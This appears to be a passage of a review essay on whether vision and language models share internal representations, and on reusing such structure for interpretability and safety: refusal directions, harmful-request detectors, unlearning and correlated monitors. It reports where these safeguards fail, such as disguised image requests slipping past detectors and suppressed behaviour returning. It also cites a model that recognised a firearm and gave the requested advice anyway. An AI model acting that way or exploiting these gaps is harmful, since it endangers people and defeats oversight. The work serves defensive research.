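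Overlap shows only whether the two circuits use the same components. To test whether corresponding parts have the same function, Nikankin and colleagues replace part of one circuit with its counterpart from the other. For example, they run an image prompt and, at the question tokens, keep the text circuit's components active instead of the image circuit's. The activations still come from the image prompt. They compare the outcome with the results from the original circuit and from swapping in random components.

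| Part of the prompt | Corrected overlap | Faithfulness after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Near 0 | No better than with random components |
| Question | 12% | Stays high |
| Final position | 38% | Stays high |

On average, the text and image circuits shared 18% of their components. The components that process the question and produce the answer were largely interchangeable, but those that process the data were not.

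The interchangeable parts work on words in both formats, since the question is the same and the answer is always a word. Their task isn't identical across formats, because when processing the question they also collect information from either a list or a picture. The result still supports shared processing after the model has analysed the picture, but it isn't evidence that the model analyses pictures and texts in the same way.

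The comparison is cruder for the data because no image patch corresponds to a single word. The researchers therefore ignored positions in the data and compared only which heads and neurons the circuits contained.

### How different components can do the same job

A circuit that shares only 12% of its components with another can still replace it if the network has spare components. Suppose heads P and Q both pass on the instruction to count trees, and later layers need a total signal of 5 and ignore any excess. P supplies 5 with text and 4.5 with images, while Q supplies 4.5 with text and 5 with images. If one head is enough, the search will choose P for text and Q for images. These two circuits have no overlap, but replacing either with the other would still supply 90% of the signal needed.

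A slight change in the ranking of components can produce low overlap, so low overlap can exaggerate how differently a network handles two formats. The overlap between two circuits for the same text task, found with different sets of prompts, would be a useful ceiling for comparison. If those circuits shared only half their components, the 38% overlap at the final position would look high. Nikankin and colleagues compare their circuits with random ones but not with such a ceiling.

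The strongest form of sharing, in which the same components perform the computation for both text and images, thus occurs only to a small extent even within one network. This is also true of Gemma-3, which was trained on both together.

### Moving image vectors to earlier layers

The researchers next examined why models make more errors on images than on text. They compared the vector for each image patch with the most similar vector in the matching text. This similarity increased from layer to layer, but mostly after information from the image had already moved to the question and answer positions.

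They therefore ran the model once, saved the image patches' vectors from a late layer, and inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run. This "back-patching" needs no training. It raised accuracy on images by 4.6 points on average and closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between images and text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL on factual recall to 17.8 for Pixtral on sentiment. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard collection of questions about photographs, accuracy rose by 3.2 to 4.6 points.

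The second run also gives the model more computation, which could help by itself. As a control, the researchers did the same with text prompts, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of the settings. However, accuracy on text was often close to 100% and could hardly rise, which weakens this evidence. The average gain of 4.6 points may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers for each task and reported the best. Repeating the procedure more than once usually lowered accuracy.

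### One dictionary for several models

Separately trained models have no components in common, so researchers compare their features instead, often with sparse autoencoders. A common version computes the active features z of a vector h, and from them a reconstruction ĥ:

z = TopK(W(h − b)), ĥ = Dz + b.

Training adjusts W, D and b to make ĥ as close to h as possible. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature.

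Bangachev and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for every model and compared the results afterwards. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) instead trained one set of 6,144 features for three vision models at once: DINOv2, SigLIP, which learned from images with captions, and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. At each training step, they picked one model at random, encoded its vectors as feature strengths, and used those strengths to reconstruct the vectors of all three models. Each model had its own W and D, but feature 10 in one model had to be feature 10 in the others.

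Over 1,000 features fired about equally often in all three models, including features for colours, thin wiry objects and dog faces. Others fired only for DINOv2, such as those for lines that converge in the distance. Features that fired more often in all three models at once also tended to contribute more to the reconstructions (r = 0.63 overall, and 0.89 among features that fired in all three at once at least 1,000 times). Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also the most universal. However, both measures rise with how often a feature fires at all, which explains part of the correlation.

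None of these models processes text. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) extended the approach to captions, with 8,192 features for DINO and for CLIP's image and text encoders. CLIP was trained on images and text, while DINO was trained only on images.

SPARC forces the encoders to use the same features for each captioned image by adding up their scores before choosing the top k. Suppose k = 2, and the image encoder gives scores of 5 to "dog", 4 to "grass" and 0 to "leash", while the text encoder gives 5, 1 and 4. If each encoder chose its own top two, the image encoder would use "dog" and "grass", and the text encoder "dog" and "leash". The sums are 10, 5 and 4, so both must use "dog" and "grass". Training can also include cross-reconstruction, in which one encoder's features must reconstruct another encoder's vector.

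To check the meaning of a feature, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the 50 images or captions that activated it most in each encoder and compared their object labels. A score of 1 means the labels occur equally often in both sets.

| Same active features required | Cross-reconstruction | Agreement of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.80 |
| Yes | No | 0.73 |
| No | Yes | 0.26 |
| No | No | 0.17 |

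Thasarathan and colleagues' method scored 0.22 on the same test. Nearly all of SPARC's advantage comes from requiring the same features to be active in every encoder, which also makes the test easier to pass. With k = 64 and about 113,000 test items, a feature in use is active on roughly 1,000 items on average. These are the same items for every encoder, so each encoder's top 50 items for that feature come from the same small pool.

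### Two dictionaries for the same model

A more basic objection to comparing features is that autoencoders may not find the same ones even in a single model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired the features one to one to maximize similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

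By this definition, two autoencoders for the small language model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,000 features. Two for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the others. Many unmatched features still had a clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up a model's representations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

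Later work makes the disagreement look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Removing the features that almost always reappeared harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable features. The unstable features often responded to word fragments or punctuation.

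As a group, the unstable features also covered similar subspaces across runs. In three dimensions, for instance, one autoencoder might place its features along the three axes, while another includes the diagonal between them. That diagonal has a cosine of only 0.58 with each axis, so it has no match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both dictionaries span the same space.

The amount of training data also affects whether features recur. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on less data for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of the features matched with 5 million tokens, and 29% matched with 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference's even with these smaller amounts of data, so good reconstruction doesn't reliably show that the features will recur. More data doesn't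 fully solve the problem, since Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens for Pythia and some features still didn't recur.

### Whether a shared dictionary finds common concepts or imposes them

These results change how to read another finding by Thasarathan and colleagues. They matched their universal features to those of an ordinary autoencoder for each vision model, with a looser threshold of 0.5. The share with a match was 38% for the vision transformer trained on labels, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. They interpret the unmatched features as a sign that joint training discovers concepts that separate training misses. But two ordinary autoencoders for the same model may disagree just as much, and the study did not train a second one for each vision model as a control.

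A shared dictionary always imposes some agreement between models, because its training rewards or requires it. Prediction on new images is a better test of what the models have in common. For every pair of models, Thasarathan and colleagues encoded new images with one model and reconstructed the other's vectors more accurately than by guessing the average vector. The second model had no part in choosing the features for these images, so the improvement must come from shared information. However, a linear map between two models would show something similar, and the result doesn't establish that either model uses these particular features as units.

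SPARC's version of this test is harder to interpret. Features from DINO explained 52% of the variance in CLIP's caption vectors, but the text encoder had helped choose which features were active, so that choice carries some information about the caption. Training the dictionary on mismatched images and captions would show how much agreement the method alone can produce.

### Features that fire for both words and pictures

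In a vision-language model, one ordinary autoencoder can process both words and image patches, so there is no need to align two models. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) did this for four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was trained on both images and text, in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*. For each feature, AI models described the image regions and the words that activated it most, summarised each group, and judged whether the summaries agreed.

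Most features fired for both modalities, but only about three in ten of these meant the same thing in both. For example, one feature responded to dogs in pictures and to "dog" and "puppy" in text. Liao and colleagues also give examples of mismatched features from an improved version of the autoencoder. One responded to pugs in pictures and to the word "umpire" in text, and another to city skylines in pictures and to descriptions of Pomeranians in text.

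The improved version groups neighbouring patches that belong together and encourages each feature to cover one group. It raised the rate of agreement by one to four points. However, fewer features now fired for both modalities, so in three of the four layers the total share of features with a common meaning fell. Multiplying the two reported rates gives these totals:

| Layer | Standard: fire for both | Of these, same meaning | Total | Improved: fire for both | Of these, same meaning | Total |
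|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 29% | 23% | 72% | 34% | 24% |
| 10 | 77% | 33% | 25% | 48% | 37% | 18% |
| 15 | 68% | 32% | 22% | 40% | 35% | 14% |
| 20 | 66% | 31% | 20% | 55% | 32% | 18% |

The true rate of agreement may be somewhat higher than three in ten, because image regions are hard to summarise. For one feature, the text summary was "Big Ben" and the image summary was a tall, ornate clock tower with a pointed spire, which a strict judge could count as different. Even so, a feature that fires for both words and pictures does not necessarily represent a shared concept.

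### From picture to word inside a language model

*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) describes an early experiment in which Schwettmann and colleagues (2023) used a linear layer to connect an image encoder trained without labels to a frozen language model trained only on text. Neurons in the language model's deeper layers, not the linear layer alone, turned the images into words. These neurons responded to particular visual concepts, and changing them altered the caption. Training on text alone had therefore produced neurons that could convert visual information into words once the linear layer supplied it in a usable form.

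*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that language models bring all kinds of input into one shared space in their middle layers. The name comes from a theory that one region of the human brain combines meaning from the different senses. The hypothesis predicts that inputs with the same meaning will have more similar vectors than unrelated inputs, and that these vectors will lie close to words in the language that dominates the training data.

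To test the second prediction, they used the logit lens, which multiplies a middle layer's vector by the output matrix to find which words it most resembles. It is simpler than the Jacobian lens because it ignores what the later layers would do to the vector. From about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32, Llama-3's vectors for Chinese text were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, the pattern reversed, and English text went through a more Chinese-like stage. BLOOM, whose training languages were more balanced, had no dominant language in the middle layers, but translations still had similar vectors.

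Arithmetic gave similar results. In Llama-3, the vector for "5+3" was similar to the vector for "five plus three", and closer to the vector for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with other values. All of these inputs are text, and the models were trained on text, so the results show similarity across notations rather than modalities.

Wu and colleagues report the same tendency for images in LLaVA, a vision-language model, and for sound in SALMONN, which takes audio and text. When they used one kind of data, such as English, to change vectors in the shared space, the output for other kinds of input changed as expected, so the later layers use this space. But LLaVA's developers trained it to connect pictures with words, so this is weaker evidence than a match between separately trained models would be.

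### A task learned from text and applied to a picture

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested whether a model can apply a task representation formed from text to an image. A model given examples such as "Greece : Athens" and "Italy : Rome" can infer that it should name the capital. Earlier work had found that a single vector near the end of the prompt summarises this task. Luo and colleagues took that vector from a prompt with five text examples and inserted it while the model processed an unrelated picture, such as one of a flag. The picture came with no examples or instructions, so the vector was the only source of information about the task.

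The six tasks included naming an animal's young and the colour of a food. The table gives the average accuracy on pictures. Guessing the most common answer among the examples gives 14%.

| Model | How the language part learned | Text examples in the prompt | Picture examples in the prompt | Vector from text examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | Text first, pictures later | 18% | – | 32% |
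| Idefics2 | Text first, pictures later | 18% | 43% | 51% |
| Mantis-Fuyu | Text and pictures together from scratch | 9% | 18% | 31% |

The inserted vector worked better than writing the same examples into the prompt, where the models often just described the picture. Luo and colleagues suggest that examples given as pictures do worse than the text-derived vector because the model must first recognise what they show, which makes the task less clear.

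LLaVA and Idefics2 were each built from a text-only language model, so the researchers could also take the task vector from that original model. This worked at least as well, with accuracies of 37% and 52%. A vector from a model that had never processed an image could therefore make the multimodal model built from it name the capital of a country shown in an image.

This is a stronger form of sharing than similar arrangements of items, because the same internal change produces the same behaviour with text and with pictures. However, the models share only the rule that links a country to its capital, and recognising the country is a separate step. The original model and its descendant also have a common history, and their task vectors remained very similar after further training on pictures (cosines of 0.95 and 0.89, compared with 0.58 for mismatched tasks). Mantis-Fuyu had no text-only ancestor,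 so its result shows that joint training can also produce a task vector that works across modalities.

### Faces drawn in text

Text can also depict things visually. ASCII art arranges ordinary characters into a picture, and SVG code describes shapes by their positions, sizes and colours. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary experiments on whether Claude models represent such drawings the same way as prose. The researchers removed all comments and labels from the drawings, then looked at which sparse autoencoder features the drawings activated in a middle layer.

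One feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the @ signs used as eyes in an ASCII face, and to the small circles used as eyes in an SVG face. In the larger Sonnet 4.5, features for eyes, noses and mouths responded to both an SVG dog and the ASCII face.

These features depend on context. An @ sign activated the eye feature when it followed a few characters that suggested the top of a head, but not by itself. When the researchers moved the code for an eye to the start of the SVG file, before the code for the face or body, the response weakened or disappeared, which makes sense because the model processes the file in order and can't use shapes that come later. In a drawing of a dog, after they moved the mouth away from the eyes in the code, the mouth feature responded most to the red collar. The model therefore seems to infer the parts from their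 place in the drawing, sometimes incorrectly.

The researchers also used plain sentences about smiles or cats to find features, then steered Sonnet 4.5 with those features while it drew an SVG face. Steering against the "smile" feature produced a frown, or a straight mouth when the steering was weaker. Steering with the same feature also turned the ASCII smile into a frown. Steering towards "cat" added ears and whiskers. Features that make the model more likely to produce a concept worked better for steering than features that only respond to it.

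Anthropic gives examples rather than success rates, so it isn't clear how often such steering works. The models also receive the drawings as text, and Anthropic does not say in the post whether they were also trained on images. The experiments are good evidence that a model can connect a word with a shape described in code. Testing the same features on photographs of faces would show whether the connection extends to pixels.

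## Using shared structure to interpret and control models

If a feature or direction found in text keeps its meaning when the input is a photograph, researchers can use text alone for some of the work of understanding and supervising vision-language models. This would save effort, because harmful sentences are easier to collect than harmful images. Most tests so far use language models with an added vision encoder, so success is weak evidence about models trained separately.

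### Reusing labels and probes

To label a feature, a researcher looks at the inputs that activate it most and describes what they have in common. A large model has tens of thousands of features, so it would help to label them once and reuse the labels for other models or other kinds of input. A reused label is correct only if the feature responds to the same things in the new model or with the new kind of input.

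Shared structure is easiest to use when one model was built from the other. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took a feature labelled "red" from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B, a text-only model. They added its direction to the image vectors in PaliGemma2-10B, a vision-language model built from Gemma-2-9B, while it processed a yellow-orange image. As they increased the steering strength, the model's most likely colour word changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. The label was therefore still valid after further training on images, and it applied to image vectors as well as text.

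Other labels transfer less well. In the autoencoders that Liao and colleagues trained on a vision-language model, only about 30% of the features that fired for both text and images meant the same thing in both, so labels based on text alone would often be wrong for images.

Words can also label visual features. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used the LatentLens tool to describe image patches in words, then searched for patches whose descriptions matched a list of dangerous things. This only works for features that have a short name. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) uses the term semantic accessibility for whether humans can put a representation into words. It treats this as a separate question from whether models share the representation, because many models could share one that no human can describe.

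A probe works in a new setting only if the property it detects has a similar direction there. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) measures this similarity as the cosine between a concept's directions in two contexts, and links it to the errors a probe makes when it is trained in one context and used in the other. In realistic settings, the cosine is rarely 1.

Suppose harmful and harmless pictures form two round clouds of vectors, each centred two standard deviations from the midpoint between them. A probe along the line joining the centres misclassifies 2.3% of the pictures. If a probe derived from text has a cosine of 0.5 with that line, the centres are only one standard deviation from the midpoint along the probe, and the error rate rises to 16%. At a cosine of 0.25, the error rate is 31%. These figures assume the threshold is exactly halfway between the clouds.

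### Why coarse agreement isn't always enough

Most of the agreement found between image and text models is coarse, so a map between them can be good at separating dogs from trucks but poor at separating similar breeds. Suppose a husky is at 0 on a line, a malamute at 1 and a truck at 10. A map from another model should place the husky at 0 but makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. An error above 5, which would put the husky closer to the truck than to its correct position, occurs less than once in a million times. An error above 0.5, which would put it closer to the malamute, occurs 31% of the time.

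When Murphy and Brostow transferred directions from language models into image classifiers, about two thirds of the directions' effect applied equally to neighbouring classes. This is a weakness for safety, where the important distinction is often a fine one. Xiao and colleagues discuss an example in which a user asks how to invite a friend to play a piano duet with both hands, and the picture suggests that the friend may not be able to use both hands. A model can recognise the piano and the person and still miss the problem.

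### Detecting harmful requests in pictures

Text-trained guard models, which are separate models that screen requests, can miss harmful requests in other languages or in pictures. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built a detector from the internal states that the main model computes anyway. To choose a layer, they compared the vectors of matching items, such as an image and its caption, with those of mismatched items:

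U = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − (1/(N(N − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(eᵢ, lⱼ),

where eᵢ and lᵢ are the vectors of a matching pair. If matching pairs have an average cosine of 0.8 and mismatched pairs 0.5, U is 0.3. They picked the layer with the highest U and trained a small neural network on its vectors to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

There is good evidence that the detector transfers across languages. Verma and colleagues trained it on about half of 73 languages, 20 of which were ciphers, and it classified prompts in the others with 81.9% accuracy. PolyGuard, a guard model that they fine-tuned on the same languages, reached 75.1%. The layer they chose for the detector scored 73.4% on a set of toxicity tests, compared with 59.1–68.3% for three other layers. The detector took 0.04 seconds and the fastest guard model took 4.85, but using the detector requires access to the model's internal states.

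Verma and colleagues trained the image detector on 3,024 harmful and 517 harmless pairs of an image and a question, so its results don't show transfer from text. They used the agreement between images and captions only to choose the layer, and they tested that choice on text, not on images. The detector caught 95.4% of harmful pairs on average over six benchmarks, compared with 88.7% for VLMGuard, which they trained on the same data. It caught 79.7% of pictures of written requests disguised in various ways, but almost none of those with one of the disguises.

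The image benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. All the harmless training pairs came from a single general benchmark, so the detector could partly have learned to recognise that benchmark's style. The false-alarm rate is unknown without a test on other harmless images. A later work with the same name, *OmniGuard* (2025), trains a guard model on text, images, video and audio, so it does not rely on transfer.

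### A refusal direction from text alone

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini tested transfer from text more directly in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026). They gave vision-language models harmful prompts that they refused and harmless ones that they answered, all in text. The difference between the average internal states is a refusal direction,

d = mean(refused) − mean(answered).

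The method uses as a detector the sign of the inner product between d and the state h for a new input. If the inner product is positive, the method controls the model by pushing h further along d, which makes a refusal more likely.

The simplest version of this fails badly, because any picture, whatever its content, shifts the model's state along d. In the earlier example of the clouds, a cosine of 0.5 puts the centre of the harmless cloud one standard deviation below the threshold. If every picture shifts by one standard deviation towards refusal, that centre lands on the threshold, and half the harmless pictures set off the alarm. D'Incà and colleagues remove the shift by averaging the states for randomly coloured images and subtracting the average from h, which requires no harmful pictures.

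They asked five models to caption safe and unsafe images, and compared their method with SASA, a safety classifier trained on multimodal examples. The table gives the percentage of images refused.

| Model | Unsafe, no intervention | Unsafe, text direction | Safe, text direction | Unsafe, SASA | Safe, SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2 | 43.3 | 1.3 | 90.0 | 71.1 |
| Molmo2 | 0.2 | 68.1 | 7.3 | 64.2 | 15.2 |
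| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2 | 70.4 | 10.3 | 60.2 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2 | 78.5 | 2.2 | 20.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.6 | 65.1 | 13.7 |

Without the correction for pictures, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images and InternVL 3.5 refused 63.9%. With the correction, the gap between refusal rates for unsafe and safe images is larger for the text direction than for SASA in four of the five models, which is impressive for a method that uses no harmful images. But the two methods have different false-alarm rates, and a fair comparison would match them. SASA was also trained on other collections of images, so a classifier trained on images more like these might do better.

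Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when unsafe images are rare. If one image in a thousand is unsafe, Qwen3-VL with the text direction would refuse about 28 harmless images for every unsafe one.

The method left accuracy on ordinary questions about images almost unchanged in four models, but in Qwen3.5, accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%, a serious loss. For unsafe videos paired with harmless-sounding questions, refusals rose from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL 3.5, where SASA reached 76.9%. This test includes no harmless videos, so it cannot measure the false-alarm rate.

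### Improving image answers with vectors from text

For control, a change to the model's internal state has to have the same effect whether the input is text or a picture. Gan and colleagues tested this on questions about where objects are and how many there are. In their most successful method, they ran sentences about a concept such as counting through a text-only language model and computed

v = mean(states at the words that express the concept) − mean(states at the other words).

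They then multiplied v by a chosen strength and added it to the states of the vision-language model built from that language model. The table compares accuracy, in percent, when they added the scaled vector at both the image and the text positions with accuracy when they used the best of 30 written prompts.

| Model | Position: unchanged | Prompt | Vector | Counting: unchanged | Prompt | Vector |
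|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 74.0 | 81.3 | 59.3 | 60.7 | 62.0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 77.3 | 83.3 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 63.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | 75.3 | 80.7 | 59.3 | 59.3 | 60.7 |

Each test had only 150 questions, so the largest gain, 7.3 points, amounts to 11 questions, and the gains in counting amount to at most four questions. The direction comes from text, but Gan and colleagues used 500 to 600 image questions per task to choose the layer and strength.

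They kept those choices for five other datasets, where the vectors raised accuracy by 7.6 points on average and prompts raised it by 1.0. Much of the vectors' gain comes from CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes, and without it the average is about 4.6 points. On CLEVR, Idefics3 went from 59.8% to 94.0% at counting. Without the vector, it had scored higher (66.5%) on a harder version of the same test, where the vector added only 2 points. The vector may therefore have corrected a problem specific to CLEVR, such as the answer format, instead of improving the model's counting.

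The effect is also not fully specific to the concept, since a vector for object attributes also improved answers about position. Comparing the vector with a random one of the same length, tuned in the same way, would show how much of the gain depends on the direction.

### Whether safety training carries over

Vision-language models mostly inherit their refusals from the language model inside them and get little safety training on images. In a pilot test by Xiao and colleagues, a model gave safe answers to 98.3% of requests when the danger was in the text, but only 53.3% when it was in the picture.

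In 37% of 200 unsafe answers examined from Qwen3-VL-8B, the model seemed to overlook the dangerous detail. In the other 63%, it responded to the detail without treating it as a risk, so most of the failures occurred after the model had recognized the detail. In one case, it correctly identified a firearm in the picture and then gave the advice the user had asked for.

The researchers also compared attention in the layers that matter most for refusal. Harmful words received 16.2% of the attention on text, and patches showing harmful things received 3.0% of the attention on images. This fits their explanation that the model makes too little use of visual warnings. But an image has many patches, so a dangerous object can get a small share because the attention is spread over more positions.

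Their repair moves the model's state on risky pictures towards its state on harmful text. On SIUO, a test in which the text and the picture are harmless separately but harmful together, it reduced unsafe answers from 46.7% to 19.8%. The share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model wasn't just refusing everything. Moving the state in this direction, without any further training, reduced unsafe answers to 25.1%.

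The model can therefore produce safer answers once something activates the state that harmful text produces. However, the repair uses 300 risky image-text pairs, so it doesn't rely on text alone. On a test with harmless text and unsafe images, it also reduced the attack success rate only from 92.5% to 64.5% in one model and from 99.8% to 90.7% in another.

### Unlearning in one modality

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a model. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) reported that unlearning with text alone reduced the success rate of attacks to below 8%, both for text attacks and for those that combined text and images. Adding images to the training data brought no further benefit and took up to six times as much computation.

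Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested both directions of transfer in three models. Their training loss was

−0.5 · loss(harmful answer) + loss(refusal) + change on ordinary inputs,

so it made harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely while keeping other behaviour the same. After unlearning with text, fewer than 5% of harmful requests presented as images succeeded in any of the models.

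Unlearning with images carried over less well to text. The table shows the share of 72 harmful text requests that still succeeded, according to a safety classifier. For the last column, Balaji and colleagues trained only the parts of the network that most affected behaviour in the other modality.

| Model | How images reach the language model | Ordinary unlearning | Selected parts only |
|---|---|---|---|
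| InstructBLIP | Compressed into 32 vectors | 2.8% | 0% |
| IDEFICS | Through extra attention layers | 9.7% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Through a small network at the input | 13.9% | 1.4% |

Balaji and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on how the model combines images with text. The pattern is plausible, but they tested only one model of each design, and 13.9% is just ten requests. They also chose the share of parts that worked best for each model. A cruder measure, which counts every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave 40.3% for LLaVA after ordinary unlearning and 43.1% after the selective version. They attribute the difference to incoherent answers that are neither refusals nor harmful.

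More worryingly, 58–69% of the behaviour that text unlearning had suppressed came back when the researchers changed how the images presented the written requests, even though transfer from text to images had seemed to work. They conclude that unlearning may have changed when the models refuse without removing the knowledge. Good transfer on one kind of image therefore doesn't guarantee good transfer on another.

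### Would convergence make interpretability easier?

Interpreting each new model from scratch takes more work as models grow. If models converge on the same concepts, researchers could identify a concept once and expect to find it again in the next model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that if learned concepts are universal, the mismatch between human and machine concepts should become less of a problem with scale.

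How much work shared structure saves depends on what recurs across models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes weak universality, in which models use the same algorithms with different internal representations, from strong universality, in which the representations also converge. Researchers could carry over labels and probes if universality is strong, but if it is weak, they would know which algorithms to look for and would have to find them again in every model.

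This hope is based on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations* traces to work by Wentworth in 2021 and Chan and colleagues in 2023. The hypothesis is that the world's structure makes certain summaries natural, such as describing a gas by its temperature instead of the motion of every molecule, and that many different learners will discover them.

A version known as natural latents makes this precise. Let X₁ be a photograph and X₂ a caption of the same scene. A summary Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

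1. Once we know Λ, the photograph tells us nothing more about the caption.
2. We can work out Λ from the photograph alone, and also from the caption alone.

Suppose two learners find summaries Λ and Λ′ that both meet these conditions. Given Λ′, the photograph and the caption are independent, so the value of Λ computed from the photograph is independent of the value computed from the caption. These two values are the same, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so Λ′ determines Λ. By the same reasoning Λ determines Λ′, so the two learners have found the same concept.

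Real captions rarely meet the conditions. If every caption includes "dog" and none includes the breed, "dog" can be natural but the breed can't, because nobody could work it out from the caption. If some captions include the breed, "dog" fails the first condition and the breed fails the second. This fits the finding that models share broad categories more than details. The proof also doesn't show that a network will learn a natural summary, or represent it as a direction that a probe can find.

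Even if models share concepts, they may use them for different purposes, as networks A and C did in the opening example. Two models could both represent danger accurately while one avoids it and the other seeks it. The model that recognised a firearm and gave advice anyway is a mild, real example of this problem, and finding its "firearm" feature would not have revealed what it would do.

Usama and Chang argue that this limitation is general. In their view, language models converge on how they represent their input but not on the computations that turn it into an answer, much as different mammals have similar early visual processing. If so, labels for input representations would carry over between models better than explanations of how a model computes its answer.

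Convergence makes a detector easier to reuse, but models can also share mistakes, which makes it harder to get an independent check. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, both miss the same request 1% of the time. If they learned the same wrong concept of harm, they miss the same 10%, and the second monitor catches nothing that the first one missed.

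### Checking a transferred detector

Suppose a researcher has trained a detector for harmful requests on a language model's internal states and wants to use it on pictures in another model. Murphy and Brostow's tests of steering directions, with unseen words, a shuffled map and the receiving model's own directions, can serve as a pattern:

1. Fit a map between the two models on ordinary captioned photographs.
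2. Leave out whole categories of harm, such as weapons, when training the detector and fitting the map. Test on these categories.
3. Fit a second map after shuffling the captions. It should fail.
4. Train a native detector on labelled pictures in the receiving model, leaving out the same categories.
5. Set every threshold on separate harmless examples so that 1% of them cause a false alarm.
6. Report errors separately for text, for pictures, and for requests that are harmful only in combination.

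The table gives invented results for 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless test items of each kind.

| Detector and input | Harmful items caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector, text | 95% | 1% |
| Transferred, pictures, old threshold | 99% | 40% |
| Transferred, pictures, new threshold | 55% | 1% |
| Shuffled map, pictures, new threshold | 2% | 1% |
| Native detector, pictures | 75% | 1% |
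| Transferred, harmful only in combination, new threshold | 15% | 1% |

With the old threshold, the transferred detector seems better on pictures than on text only because it flags so many pictures. With the new threshold, it catches 55% of harmful pictures, compared with 2% for the shuffled map, so nearly all of its success depends on matching the right concepts. The native detector catches 75%, so transfer provides about 73% of the native detector's advantage over the shuffled map, since (55 − 2)/(75 − 2) = 0.73. With 200 harmful pictures, the 95% interval around 55% runs from about 48% to 62%, so the native detector is clearly better.

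Whether the transferred detector is good enough depends on how common harmful pictures are. If one picture in a thousand is harmful, only about one alarm in 19 will be correct. The researcher should also test the detector on harmless pictures that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a kitchen knife beside vegetables, because random photographs would test only whether it can make coarse distinctions. Reporting only the average catch rate over text, pictures and combinations, which is 55%, would hide that the detector misses 85% of the requests that are harmful only in combination.
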